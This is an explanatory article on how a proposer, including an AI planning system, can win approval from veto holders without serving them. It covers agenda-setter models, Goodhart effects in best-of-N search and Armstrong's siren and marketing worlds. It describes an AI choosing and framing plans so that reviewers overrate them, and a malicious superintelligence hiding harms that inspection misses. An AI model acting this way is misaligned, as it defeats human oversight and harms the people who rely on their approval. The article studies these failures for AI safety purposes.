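# Gaming of veto holders' approval by an optimizing proposer

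## What an approval check is and how it becomes a target

An approval check is a rule under which a proposal goes ahead only if every party that holds a veto accepts it. Treaties, constitutions and business partnerships use rules of this form, and some people who worry about powerful AI systems would let such a system act only on plans that everyone affected had agreed to. The rule protects people to the extent that their agreement reflects whether a plan is really acceptable to them. Agreement can become a less reliable sign of this when the person or system writing the proposals optimizes them to pass, searching for whatever content and wording will get them accepted. Economists, political scientists and AI researchers have studied parts of this problem.

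In a hypothetical case, a river basin needs a new plan for sharing its water, and the authorities use a planning system to draft it. The system is software that can write and compare thousands of plans. The plan needs the consent of a city, an irrigation district that supplies farmers, and a community that fishes downstream. If any of them refuses, last year's allocation carries over.

The planning system is the proposer, the person or system that chooses which proposal to put forward and how to present it. The city, the irrigation district and the fishing community are veto holders, parties who can each stop a proposal by refusing it. Last year's allocation is the status quo, which is what happens if any of them refuses. Political scientists use nearly the same idea. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined a "veto player" as any individual or collective actor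 whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. A collective actor, such as a chamber of parliament, agrees by majority vote, so it can approve a proposal that many of its members oppose.

Some real arrangements come close to this picture. The *Great Lakes St Lawrence River Basin Water Resources Compact*, an agreement among eight US states, prohibits new or increased diversions of water, with listed exceptions. When an exception goes to the states' council, the council must approve it unless at least one member votes to disapprove. The first test came in 2016 from Waukesha, Wisconsin, a city under court order to deal with radium in its wells, and the eight states approved its request unanimously, according to CBS News' *Gov. Dayton Votes To Support Great Lakes Diversion*. North Central Region Water Network's *Great Lakes Governors Approve and Set Conditions for Limited Diversion* reports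 that Waukesha had first applied for 10.1 million gallons a day to serve an area that included several neighboring towns. The council cut the amount to about 8 million and required the city to return an equal volume of treated water. The need for unanimous approval changed the plan in the other states' favor, as such a rule is meant to do, so aiming at approval cannot in itself be the problem.

### Why people propose vetoes

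The obvious alternative to an approval check is to write down a single measure of how good a plan is for everybody and have the planning system maximize it. Someone must then decide how much growth in the city makes up for a lost fishery. Suppose the status quo counts as zero for each party. Plan A is worth 4 to the city, 2 to the farmers and 1 to the fishing community. Plan B is worth 9, 3 and −4. A system that maximizes the sum picks plan B, by 8 to 7, and leaves the fishing community worse off than under the status quo. Under an approval check, the community refuses plan B, and plan A can still pass. The check lets each party look after its own interests without anyone having to write down the correct joint measure.

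James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock gave the classic argument for unanimity in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), a founding work in the economic study of politics. One chapter, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, relates the harm a person expects from other people's decisions to the number of people who must agree before the group acts. That expected harm falls to zero at unanimity, since nobody willingly accepts a harm they can block. But bargaining becomes much harder, because each person now has a monopoly on their own consent. The next chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, adds that unanimous support lets us judge a change to be an improvement without comparing one person's utility with another's. An adviser can propose a policy that they presume benefits everyone, and the support it receives tests that presumption.

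Joint measures also encourage exaggeration. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) discusses an earlier AI system that drafted group statements and scored them with welfare functions. These ranged from functions that gave everyone equal weight to one that counted only the most dissenting participant. All of them weigh the strength of one person's preference against another's, so they may reward people who overstate how much they like or dislike an option.

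*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often averaging overrides a minority's objections. It models a person as approving an option if its utility to them reaches a personal threshold. An approval check is the special case in which everybody must approve. The paper compares several rules on data that included 60 problems built from a survey of 301 people about priorities for kidney transplants. One rule admitted any option whose average utility exceeded the average threshold. In 27 of the 60 problems, it admitted at least one option that a like-minded group could have blocked even with less blocking power than its share of the voters would give it. Simple majority approval did so in 37.

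These arguments assume that nobody who accepts a plan turns out worse off by their own standards, which matters a great deal when somebody optimizes the proposals. Dong and colleagues take people's utilities as given and assume that they vote truthfully. *The Rule of Unanimity* states the standard economic criterion, which defines "better off" and "worse off" by the preferences that people reveal in their behavior.

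### Whether many parties soften extreme optimization

Vetoes are also of interest when the proposer is very capable. "Value fragility" is the claim that when an agent optimizes the world intensely for its own values, the result tends to be worth little to anyone whose values differ even slightly. In 2024 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote that he did not yet see a very strong argument for the common intuition that this danger shrinks when many agents with different values share power. If many agents divided up the universe and each filled its own part with a different office supply, someone who cares about none of those supplies would be no better off than in a universe of paperclips.

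Carlsmith looked for ways the intuition might hold. He considered whether checks from other agents might stop each agent from pushing its optimization to the extreme, say from 90% to 99.9999% of the utility it could get. He had trouble finding a compelling example, and noted that the most an agent can get always depends on its options, whether or not it has rivals. He still thought it worth exploring whether friction between agents produces something healthier than a division of the spoils, and asked anyone who believed it does to explain how.

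Carlsmith's puzzle concerns a person whose values have no share of the power at all, whereas a veto holder can at least refuse. But the remark about options still applies. A veto removes some of the proposer's options, and the proposer can then optimize just as hard over the plans that remain, including any that remain only because a veto holder has misjudged them.

### What passing shows

A small model makes that last point exact. Write Vᵢ(x) for the true value of proposal x to veto holder i, meaning its value by that party's own standards given a full understanding of what the proposal would do. Write Sᵢ for the value of the status quo to the same party, and m for the message with which the proposer presents x: the summary, the maps, the forecasts. The veto holder cannot observe Vᵢ(x). It forms an estimate Eᵢ(x, m) and accepts if

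Eᵢ(x, m) ≥ Sᵢ.

The review error is the estimate minus the true value, Rᵢ(x, m) = Eᵢ(x, m) − Vᵢ(x). Substituting, veto holder i accepts exactly when

Vᵢ(x) + Rᵢ(x, m) ≥ Sᵢ.

The acceptance set contains every proposal that all veto holders would accept, given what each is shown. For simplicity, the model treats Sᵢ as known. A proposer would get the same result by making the status quo look worse than it is as by making the proposal look better.

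Plan B is worth −4 to the fishing community, so the community refuses it if it judges correctly. With a review error of +5, its estimate is 1 and all three parties accept. The community would also have estimated plan A at 1, correctly, so the two acceptances look the same from outside. Passing the check shows that every party's estimate was high enough, but not that the true values were. Underestimates also do damage by blocking plans that would have helped everyone, but an optimizing proposer has no reason to seek them out.

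If no review error exceeds some small amount ε, no plan that passes can leave a veto holder more than ε worse off than under the status quo, however hard the proposer searches. This guarantee requires the limit to hold for every plan and every message the proposer could choose. Reviewers who judge ordinary plans well may be badly wrong about a few strange ones, so a good average record is weak evidence of their accuracy on the particular plan a search finds.

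### Goodhart's law

The general form of this difficulty is Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart originally remarked in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for control. Keith Hoskin later reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularized it (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025, *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*). A measure may track a goal well in ordinary cases, but someone who optimizes hard for the measure ends up among cases where it no longer does. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe a regulator who cannot act on the true goal directly and so permits any state of the world whose score on some metric reaches a threshold. An approval check has the same form, with the veto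 holders' estimates as the scores and the status quo as the threshold. Approval is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for acceptability.

The amount of harm depends on how the errors are distributed. Majka and El-Mhamdi treat the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy, just as an estimate here is the true value plus a review error, and examine how the goal changes as the required proxy value rises. If the goal and discrepancy both follow bell curves and the goal varies more, the goal keeps rising too, even though its correlation with the proxy fades among the highest scorers. In their other example, very large discrepancies are much more common than very large values of the goal and tend to occur where the goal is low. The expected value of the goal then falls to its minimum.

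*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which is about training general-purpose AI, argues that nobody can tell in advance which of these cases they are in, because nobody can express the true goal mathematically. Much of that argument also applies to vetoes, because mapping the review errors over all possible plans would require knowing the values that the vetoes were meant to reveal. The pass mark helps a little. The mathematical results concern ever higher scores, but a plan only has to reach Sᵢ, and a proposer willing to stop there needs only enough error to lift the plan's score to that level.

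### Three kinds of proposer

Proposers differ in what they are after, and this affects how they use review error.

Some proposers have a goal of their own and treat approval as a constraint. For example, planning software that a water company built to maximize its sales would look for the plan that sells the most water among those that will pass. It would concede as little as it could, and any review error in its favor would let it concede that much less. Manheim and Garrabrant describe an adversarial version of Goodhart's law that fits this case. An agent sees which metric the regulator uses and selects options in which whatever inflates that metric also tends to advance the agent's goal. When the regulator chooses among those options, its choice serves the agent.

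A different kind of proposer has no stake in the water and only maximizes the chance of approval. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a system for finding common ground in a group, is a working example close to this. Participants write down their opinions on a question. One language model drafts a set of candidate group statements, for instance 32, and a second model predicts how each participant would rank them. The system combines the predicted rankings as in a ranked-choice election and shows the group the winner. Tessler and colleagues report that, when the developers compared versions with parts removed, this simulated election contributed most to high endorsement.

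The Habermas Machine does not give anyone a veto, and its participants can read everything they endorse, which probably keeps review error low. A water plan with effects spread over decades leaves far more room for review error. A proposer that optimizes only for approval gains as much from a point of review error as from a point of real benefit to the fishing community, and will use whichever is easier to find. Critics of AI mediation doubt that approval is enough even for short statements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) finds that they often argue that endorsement alone is not a sufficient measure of good deliberation, and that participants must also be able to trace, contest and reshape how a system represents their contributions.

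Some proposers mean well but owe their position or their habits to past approvals. Suppose several consultants all honestly try to serve the basin, and those whose plans pass get the next contract. After some years, the consultants still in business are good at writing plans that pass, partly because their plans are good and partly because their habits of emphasis happen to raise estimates. Training can have the same effect on an AI system. The drafting model in the Habermas Machine, for example, learned from statements that participants had rated highly. Manheim and Garrabrant call the simplest mechanism regressional, meaning that selecting on an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it, and they hold that this happens with every inexact metric. AI researchers have measured how large the effect gets when a model trains against a learned predictor of human approval, where it is known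 as reward-model overoptimization. Good intentions presumably limit the damage, since an honest proposer will correct the errors it notices, but it may not notice many.

### Where approval can fail

The choice of proposal is one source of review error. A planning system that searches thousands of plans for the one most likely to be approved will tend to choose one that the reviewers overrate, even if the system shows them everything. Some writers on AI call a future chosen for how good it looks a "marketing world".

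A plan's unseen effects are another. Vᵢ(x) depends on everything the plan would do, but the estimate covers only the effects somebody examines. If plan B meets the city's demand by pumping groundwater that feeds the river, and no party's experts have modeled the aquifer, nobody's estimate will include the fishing community's loss.

Presentation can also raise a party's estimate without changing the plan. An accurate summary of the river's average yearly flow may win approval from a fishing community that would have refused if it had seen the flow in dry years. If each party receives its own summary, the proposer can also show the city, the farmers and the fishing community different parts of the plan. Publishing every document would expose the selective use of averages, but it would not help with the aquifer, which no document covers.

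## What a veto secures when everyone sees the whole proposal

If veto holders make no review errors, no plan can pass that would leave any of them worse off than refusing it would. How much they gain from a plan that passes depends largely on who writes the proposals, and political scientists have a standard model for working out that gain.

### One proposer and one veto holder

The model comes from Romer and Rosenthal (1978). *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* studied referendums on local budgets, in which officials choose the proposal on the ballot and the law fixes what happens if voters reject it. Voters might prefer a smaller budget to either outcome, but they can't vote for one. Romer and Rosenthal called whoever chooses the proposal the "agenda setter" and assumed that it wants the largest budget it can get. Its motives may be sincere, as with a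 school superintendent who believes that schools deserve more money.

*Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) sets out a version in which policies lie on a line, with the status quo at 0 and the proposer's ideal at 1. In the river basin, the line could measure how much extra water goes to the city. Suppose the only veto holder has its ideal at 0.3 and judges every policy by its distance from that point. The status quo is 0.3 away, so the veto holder accepts anything from 0 to 0.6. The proposer offers 0.6, the acceptable policy closest to its own ideal.

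The veto holder ends up as far from its ideal as it started, on the other side. Any policy between 0 and 0.6 would have made it better off, but the proposer had no reason to offer one. The proposer's distance from its own ideal falls from 1 to 0.4, so it takes the whole gain from the agreement without hiding anything. More generally, a veto holder with its ideal at θ accepts a positive offer p when p ≤ 2θ. If θ is at least 0.5, the proposer gets its ideal policy.

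This calculation assumes that the proposer knows θ. Kim and colleagues also consider a case where only the veto holder knows it, and the proposer considers every value from some negative number up to 1 equally likely. If losses grow with the square of the distance from each side's ideal, the proposer's best single offer is 2/3. A veto holder whose ideal is 0.45 accepts and ends up about 0.22 away from it instead of 0.45. But a veto holder whose ideal is 0.3 refuses, although both sides would have preferred 0.5 to no agreement. The proposer's ignorance therefore benefits some veto holders and leaves others without a deal. A system that predicts people's preferences well, as the Habermas Machine tries to do, could bring the outcome closer to the one where the veto holder gains nothing.

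Veto holders can also do better if they can rewrite the proposal, which the model does not allow. The Great Lakes states, for example, rewrote Waukesha's request.

### Adding veto holders

Adding a second veto holder at 0.45 leaves the offer at 0.6, because the second would accept anything up to 0.9 but the first still refuses anything above 0.6. The second benefits from the first's veto, ending 0.15 from its ideal. If it were the only veto holder, the offer would be 0.9, which is 0.45 from its ideal.

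If a third veto holder is added at −0.1, nothing passes. That veto holder accepts only policies between −0.2 and 0, and the proposer prefers none of these to the status quo. The proposer and the first two veto holders would all gain from a policy of 0.3, but the third would veto it. Such deadlock tends to become more likely as the number of veto holders grows.

### A worse status quo

If the status quo is −0.2 instead of 0, the single veto holder at 0.3 would end up 0.5 from its ideal by refusing. It therefore accepts anything up to 0.8, and the proposer offers 0.8. For a veto holder with ideal θ and a status quo at s, the highest acceptable offer is 2θ − s. Each step the status quo moves away from the veto holder's ideal lets the proposer move its offer one step closer to 1, until it gets there. The veto holder is still no worse off than if it had refused, but it is worse off than under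 the old status quo.

A worse status quo can also break a deadlock. With the status quo at −0.5, the veto holder whose ideal is −0.1 would accept anything up to 0.3, including policies it would have refused when the status quo was 0. Everyone's agreement to such a policy is weak evidence that they like it.

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the effect with a highway department that wants to build a new bridge, which requires demolishing the old one. The worse the old bridge, the more voters will agree to spend on its replacement. If the old bridge is bad enough, the department can win approval for a design so expensive that every voter would have preferred a cheaper one. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would recommend the same new bridge however bad the old one was, as long as the new bridge was worth building at all.

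Romer and Rosenthal concluded that a large majority of voters may be better off if officials can raise some money without asking. If officials must seek approval for every dollar, a refusal leaves voters with no service at all. In the 1970s, members of Congress proposed a "zero-base" review of federal programs at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that the threat of a zero budget could strengthen the agencies whose programs Congress least wanted to lose.

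### Evidence from Oregon schools

Oregon's school tax rules made it possible to test the model. A school district could levy a set amount each year without a vote, and needed voters' approval for anything more. The permitted amount started from a figure tied to the district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6% a year. It varied widely and was zero in many districts, and the officials who wrote the budgets could not control it. The model predicts that, other things equal, districts with a low permitted amount will spend more. If competition forced officials to offer what the median voter wanted, the permitted amount should make no difference to spending.

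Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, analyzed the votes in 111 districts for the 1971–72 school year. They estimated that a district needed about $211 per student to keep its schools open. Officials proposed budgets 14.3% higher where voters perceived the status quo as just below that level than where voters perceived it as just above, after allowing for differences such as family income and the local tax burden. Some districts did close their schools for several months after voters rejected the budget.

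The estimates only partly support the simple model. Above the threshold, a 10% higher status quo was associated with a proposal nearly 2% higher, whereas the model with full information predicts a lower one. In Romer and Rosenthal's work on uncertain turnout, a higher status quo could raise or lower the proposal. The Oregon data support the claim that officials can exploit a threatened shutdown better than they support the claim that every small worsening of the status quo raises spending.

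These voters were also not fully informed. State aid averaged about $229 per student and was part of the status quo, but voters behaved almost as if it did not exist. If they had taken it into account, nearly every district would have been above the threshold. Much of the threat therefore depended on voters overestimating how bad a refusal would be.

A later rule change provides a more direct test. From 1987 through 1990, Oregon's "safety net" let a district that lost its vote still spend at least as much as the year before, in nominal dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that the safety net sharply limited officials' ability to win approval for relatively large budgets by using the status quo as a threat.

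Some proposers press their advantage less hard than the model assumes. *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, which covers Oregon votes from 1981 to 1986, finds that large districts used low fallback budgets and implied threats of closure to obtain more spending than voters wanted. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley studied 544 districts in New York and also found that large districts behaved more like budget-maximizers, while small districts made proposals closer to what the median voter wanted.

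### Repeated proposals under majority rule

In Oregon, each district's electorate acted as a single veto holder that decided by majority vote. Officials could try again after losing, and 42 of the 111 districts needed between two and four attempts. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) examines how much a proposer can achieve over several rounds when each proposal that passes becomes the status quo for the next.

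Political scientists have known since the 1970s that a proposer can lead shortsighted voters almost anywhere by putting proposals to them in the right order. Later work suggested that voters who look ahead are much harder to lead, but in that work the proposer generally had to fix its list of proposals in advance. Ali and colleagues let the proposer choose each proposal in light of the votes so far. They found that, in a wide class of problems, the proposer then has as much power over voters who look ahead as it has over shortsighted ones, even though it can make no binding promises.

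Their result depends on a condition they call manipulability. A problem is manipulable if, for every policy except the proposer's favorite, there is another policy that both the proposer and a majority of voters strictly prefer. Given enough rounds, the proposer gets its favorite from every starting point if and only if this condition holds. With a finite list of policies and no ties in anyone's preferences, one round fewer than the number of policies is enough.

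Their main example has four policies, w, x, y and z. Three voters with the following preferences are enough to produce it:

| | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer | w | x | y | z |
| Voter 1 | z | w | x | y |
| Voter 2 | x | y | z | w |
| Voter 3 | y | z | w | x |

The status quo is z, and there are three rounds. One majority prefers y to z, another prefers x to y, and a third prefers w to x.

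We can find the outcome by working backward. In the last round, the proposer will offer its favorite among the policies that a majority prefers to the current status quo, which is y if the status quo is z, x if it is y, and w if it is x. In the first round, the proposer offers y. If y passes, the group will move to x and then to w in the remaining two rounds. If y fails, the group will move from z to y and then to x. The voters are therefore choosing between w and x. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w, so they vote for y, and they support the next two proposals for the same reason. The group finishes at w, although all three voters prefer z, where they started.

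The condition can fail. If a majority preferred x to w, the proposer could not replace x, since no other policy would appeal to both the proposer and a majority. Policies on a single line are not manipulable unless the proposer already wants what the median voter wants, because a majority will block any move from the median voter's ideal toward the proposer's. But when policies vary along three or more dimensions and people judge them by distance from their ideals, the condition almost always holds, even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the proposer wants something very different. A proposer facing a one-issue decision can therefore gain by bundling other issues into it.

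The deadline matters too. An earlier version of the paper, *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2022), reworks the example with no fixed last round, so bargaining ends only when the proposer stops or loses a vote. Starting from z, the proposer can then get no further than y. A majority prefers x to y but refuses to move there because it expects the proposer to continue to w. With a known deadline, the proposer can offer x in the final round and voters can be sure that nothing will follow, so a proposer in this position may benefit from inventing a deadline.

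### Why a real veto is different

A veto protects the party that holds it but may do nothing for anyone else. Voter 1 likes z best but cannot keep it, because voters 2 and 3 can outvote it. If voter 1 had a veto, it could refuse every proposal, and the group would stay at z. If only voter 2 had a veto, it would let y and then x pass and would stop there. Voter 2 would get its favorite policy, while voters 1 and 3 would both end up with something they like less than z.

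Requiring a larger majority is a poor substitute for a veto. Ali and colleagues show this for problems in which the proposer can redistribute money or other benefits. If anyone other than the proposer has something to lose, the proposer can take some of it and divide it between itself and the other voters. All but one of the voters gain, so the proposal passes under any rule that doesn't let one person's objection block it. In the next round the proposer can take from someone else. Even though the voters foresee this, the proposer gets its favorite outcome in no more rounds than there are voters. With 101 voters, that takes at most 101 rounds, even if each proposal needs 100 votes to pass.

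An informed veto holder can block every proposal in every round, so they never have to accept less than the status quo gives them. This holds however many rounds there are and however cleverly the proposer orders its offers.

In a last made-up example, three parties hold 40, 30 and 30 units of money, and a proposer with nothing can suggest any division of the 100. Under majority rule, the proposer can get all 100 in three rounds. If all three parties have vetoes, it gets nothing, because any gain would leave at least one of them with less. If only the first party has a veto, that party keeps about 40 and the proposer takes nearly all of the other 60. The veto protects what the first party had at the start, whether or not that was a fair share. If the proposer could first arrange for a refusal to leave that party with 10, the same veto would secure only about 10.

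## Searching many proposals for one that passes

An informed veto holder can refuse every harmful proposal, but real veto holders will misjudge some. If they misjudge only a few, a proposal drawn at random will rarely be one of them. But a proposer that can search many proposals may be able to find such a proposal every time, without making any false statements.

In an invented example, the river basin's planning system can draft 1,000,000 plans. Of these, 10,000 are good, meaning they would leave every veto holder at least as well off as under the status quo. The other 990,000 are bad. The veto holders read each plan in full, approve all the good ones, and wrongly approve 990 (0.1%) of the bad ones. So 10,990 plans would pass, and one picked at random from these has a 91% chance of being good.

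Suppose a water company runs the planning system and wants to sell as much water as possible. The plans that sell the most are bad because the extra water comes out of the fishing community's share. The company's favorites among the plans that would pass are all among the 990 bad ones, so it submits one of those every time. The veto holders would still reject 99.9% of the bad plans, but the company never submits the ones they would reject.

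A more accurate check can still let bad plans through. If the veto holders wrongly approved only 0.01% of bad plans, 99% of the plans that passed would be good, but the company would still have 99 bad plans to choose from. The company also doesn't need to look at all million plans. At the original error rate, a random sample of 1,000 plans has a 63% chance of containing at least one bad plan that passes, and a sample of 5,000 has a 99% chance.

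The company needs to predict which plans will pass, or learn this from repeated submissions. Its interests must also conflict with the veto holders'. If a plan's sales were unrelated to whether it was good, the company's favorite would be good 91% of the time, the same as a random one. The conflict makes this a case of the adversarial Goodhart effect that Manheim and Garrabrant describe.

### Picking the plan with the highest estimate

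A proposer with no stake in the water might submit the plan that the veto holders rate highest. A single veto holder's estimate is again the true value plus the review error, E = V + R. Suppose V follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) across all the candidate plans, with mean μ and variance a. Suppose R is also normal, with mean zero and variance b, and independent of V.

If the estimate turns out to be e, how much is the plan really worth on average? We can split V into a part proportional to the estimate, kE, and a remainder, V − kE, and choose k so that the remainder is uncorrelated with E. The covariance of V with E is a, because R is independent of V, and the variance of E is a + b. The right choice is therefore k = a/(a + b). For variables like these, uncorrelated also means independent, so knowing the estimate tells us nothing about the remainder, which averages μ − kμ. Adding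 the two parts gives

average V, given an estimate of e = μ + k(e − μ).

Since k is less than 1, the true value tends to lie closer to the mean than the estimate does, which statisticians call shrinkage. Suppose the status quo is worth 0, the average plan is worth −2, and the two variances are equal, so that k is 1/2. A plan that the veto holder estimates at 0 just passes, but such plans are worth −1 on average. The estimate would have to be 2 for the average true value to be 0.

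This is the regressional Goodhart effect, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the highest one probably contains an upward error. A veto holder could correct for this by shrinking every estimate before deciding. But the correction requires the right mean and variances, and *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, warns that a wide enough search will also find any flaws in those.

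The error the proposer picks up depends on how many plans it searches. The chance that a normal error with standard deviation σ exceeds some large t falls roughly as exp(−t²/2σ²). Among K plans, the expected number with an error above t is K times that chance, which drops to one at about t = σ√(2 log K), using natural logarithms. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), which is about choosing among a language model's answers, states more precisely that the largest of K normal draws averages at most σ√(2 log K) and gets close to it as K grows. With σ = 1, the average is about 2.5 for 100 plans, 3.9 for 10,000 and 4.9 for a million.

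The error grows slowly as the search widens, and the proposer is also selecting for real value. Suppose the plans' real values and the errors in the veto holder's estimates both have variance 1. The highest-rated of 100 plans then has an estimate about 3.5 above the mean, half of it real value and half error. For the highest-rated of a million, the figure is about 6.9, split the same way. If the average plan is worth −2, the first plan is really worth about −0.2 and the second about 1.4. In this model, a wider search makes the veto holder overrate the chosen plan by more but still leaves them better off.

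### Errors that are occasionally huge

The good news depends on errors following a bell curve, or normal distribution, in which very large errors are far rarer than large ones. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, a mathematical post from 2023, notes that a normal variable at least four standard deviations above its mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least five above. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability falls much less between a large error and a larger one.

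Suppose good plans are worth 1, bad plans are worth 0, and one plan in 100 is good. A veto holder estimates that some plan is worth 10. That estimate is too high by 9 if the plan is good and by 10 if it is bad. It is therefore evidence that the plan is good only to the extent that overestimates of 9 are more common than overestimates of 10.

| Distribution of errors | Frequency of an error of 9 relative to 10 | Chance that the plan is good |
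|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | about 13,000 times | 99% |
| Laplace, scale 1 (frequency falls by the same factor with every unit) | 2.7 times | 2.7% |
| Power law (frequency proportional to 1/t³) | 1.4 times | 1.4% |

If the estimate is 100 instead of 10, the probability rises to nearly 100% in the normal case, stays at 2.7% in the Laplace case, and falls to 1.03% in the power-law case. An extremely high estimate therefore provides almost no evidence in the power-law case.

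*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for true values that have an upper limit and errors independent of them. As the search widens, the true value of the top-rated candidate rises to the maximum if errors are normal, levels off if they are Laplace, and falls back to the average of all candidates if they are heavy-tailed. Even with heavy-tailed errors, some searching usually helps at first, so there is a best number of candidates to look at.

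The largest error also grows much faster with the number of candidates when errors are heavy-tailed. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that, for distributions whose tails shrink roughly like exp(−t^θ), the score of the best of n candidates grows at most on the order of (log n)^(1/θ). Normal errors have θ = 2, so going from 100 candidates to a million multiplies this bound by about 1.7. With θ = 1/2, the factor is 9. For the power law in the table, the largest error grows with the square root of the number of candidates, so the factor is 100.

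It is hard to know in advance which case applies. Gui and colleagues show that a fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores can affect at most about 1% of choices when the proposer picks the best of 10 candidates, but up to 63% when it picks from 1,000. Someone who tests a panel of reviewers on a few dozen ordinary plans would miss such a fault. On public data with real reward models (AI systems that learn to predict how good an answer is), Gui and colleagues found that these failures were rare and occurred only in code generation. This is mildly reassuring, but the data had only 32 answers per problem, and a planning system might compare many thousands of plans.

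### Errors that depend on the plan

*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* states without proof that, if errors are independent of true value, picking the candidate with the highest estimate is never worse on average than picking at random from all the candidates. This guarantee is weak when 99% of the candidates are bad, because a random pick would then usually be bad too. The post also describes independence as doubtful in practice, since more complicated plans probably have larger effects and are harder to evaluate. Some very good proposals, such as formal proofs, are nevertheless easy to check.

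If the errors aren't independent of the options' true values, the top-rated option can be worse than a random one even when the errors are normally distributed. Arbital gives an example with five actions worth $10 each, estimated with a standard deviation of $2, and five worth −$20 each, estimated with a standard deviation of $100. Every estimate is unbiased, but the highest belongs to one of the bad actions about nine times in ten.

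More searching makes this worse. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study language models that write many answers to a problem, with a scoring model choosing one. Suppose the scores of right answers have mean m₁ and standard deviation s₁, and those of wrong answers have mean m₂ and standard deviation s₂. If right answers score higher on average but wrong ones vary more, a right answer will tend to win when there are few candidates and a wrong one when there are many. We can estimate the crossover by setting the highest scores of the two groups equal:

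m₁ + s₁√(2 log n) = m₂ + s₂√(2 log n), which gives n = exp[(m₁ − m₂)² / 2(s₂ − s₁)²].

Suppose the average estimate is 3 lower for bad plans than for good ones, and the standard deviation is 1 for good plans and 2 for bad ones. The top-scoring bad plan then overtakes the top-scoring good one at around 90 candidates. If the standard deviation for bad plans is 1.5 instead, this happens at around 66 million. The formula is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the safe amount of searching depends heavily on how uncertain reviewers are about bad plans, which they are unlikely to know precisely.

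If true value and error have covariance c, the shrinkage coefficient k becomes (a + c)/(a + b + 2c), as Majka and El-Mhamdi derive. It is negative when c is below −a. For example, with a = 1, b = 9 and c = −2, k is −1/6, so each extra point of estimated value goes with a loss of a sixth of a point of true value. k can be negative only if errors vary more than true values and tend to be largest on the worst plans. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that the goal varies more than the error, which rules out a negative k.

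Search can also create a dependence that past proposals did not have. In what Manheim and Garrabrant call the extremal Goodhart effect, selection reaches cases where the old relationship between proxy and goal breaks down. Their example is an instrument that reads wind speeds accurately up to its design limit and too low beyond it. In the causal effect, someone acts on the proxy directly. Suppose careful teams tend to write both good plans and long technical appendices, so reviewers come to trust plans with long appendices. A planning system that discovers this can lengthen the appendix without improving the plan, and appendix length then no longer indicates quality.

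### Siren worlds and marketing worlds

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, applied this kind of reasoning to choosing whole futures in *Siren worlds and the perils of over-optimised search* (2014). He imagined a malicious superintelligent AI that can only design future worlds and show them to people. If people approve of a world, it comes about exactly as designed. The AI must carry out every step honestly, so it can do harm only through its choice of worlds.

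People would judge these worlds by what Armstrong calls inspection criteria. These include people's values, what they examine in a world, how they follow up a first impression, and which summaries and yardsticks they use. The criteria are much simpler than an entire future, so the AI can look for a world that meets them and contains as much misery as possible everywhere else. Armstrong calls this a siren world.

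An unlimited search through every possible future would find siren worlds even if no malicious AI were involved, because they are possible worlds. They might be rare, since each needs both hidden horrors and the means of hiding them. Armstrong grants that good worlds may well outnumber them, and that a random pick from the top contenders might be more likely to be a good world than a siren world.

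Armstrong thinks a search for the most appealing world has another problem. The winner would be a marketing world, in which everything serves to win over the inspector. It may be terrible even if nobody has deliberately hidden anything terrible in it, because making a world seem good can conflict with making it good. For example, people who are really happy don't spend all day saying so. Armstrong asks readers to imagine two superintelligences competing for the highest score on some known scale. One looks after happy people and leaves them free. The other has an obvious advantage, because it has puppets that it can make do or appear to feel anything. Adding more stages of inspection does not remove this advantage, because the search will then favor worlds that pass every stage.

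Armstrong's remedy is to search less hard. People could satisfice, or settle for a good enough option, by choosing at random among all the worlds they judged to be really great. They could also limit how many random worlds they search, though a thousand would probably include no good ones, and he guessed that it might take at least a trillion. He preferred a commenter's suggestion to take the first acceptable world that turns up. Or they could consider only the outcomes of 25 realistic yes-or-no decisions, which gives about 33 million worlds. He added that this works only if none of the decisions puts an AI in charge that is itself optimizing for the inspection criteria.

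In the discussion below the post, he wrote that if one world in 10¹⁰⁰ is acceptable and one in 10¹²⁰ is a siren or marketing world, a random search of 10¹⁰¹ worlds will almost certainly find an acceptable world and no siren or marketing worlds.

### Whether the top scorer is worse than a random acceptable plan

Several commenters thought Armstrong had not shown that optimizing makes things worse. One agreed that the highest-scoring world will rarely be the best one, but saw no reason to expect it to be worse than a random world that meets the criteria. If scores and true values are unrelated among the acceptable worlds, the top scorer should be about average for that group. And if the criteria are people's best estimate of what is good, the top scorer is still their best choice.

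Armstrong answered that resources are limited. The world with the most bananas probably has no apples, and similarly, a world that puts everything into seeming good has less left for being good. Another commenter replied that the things people value tend to occur together. Optimizing a car for speed and fuel efficiency also makes it aerodynamic, and a society with good education and equality will probably do well on much else. Armstrong agreed that this could happen, but said that a marketing world is optimized to persuade, so the appearance of liberty would replace real liberty wherever the appearance was more persuasive.

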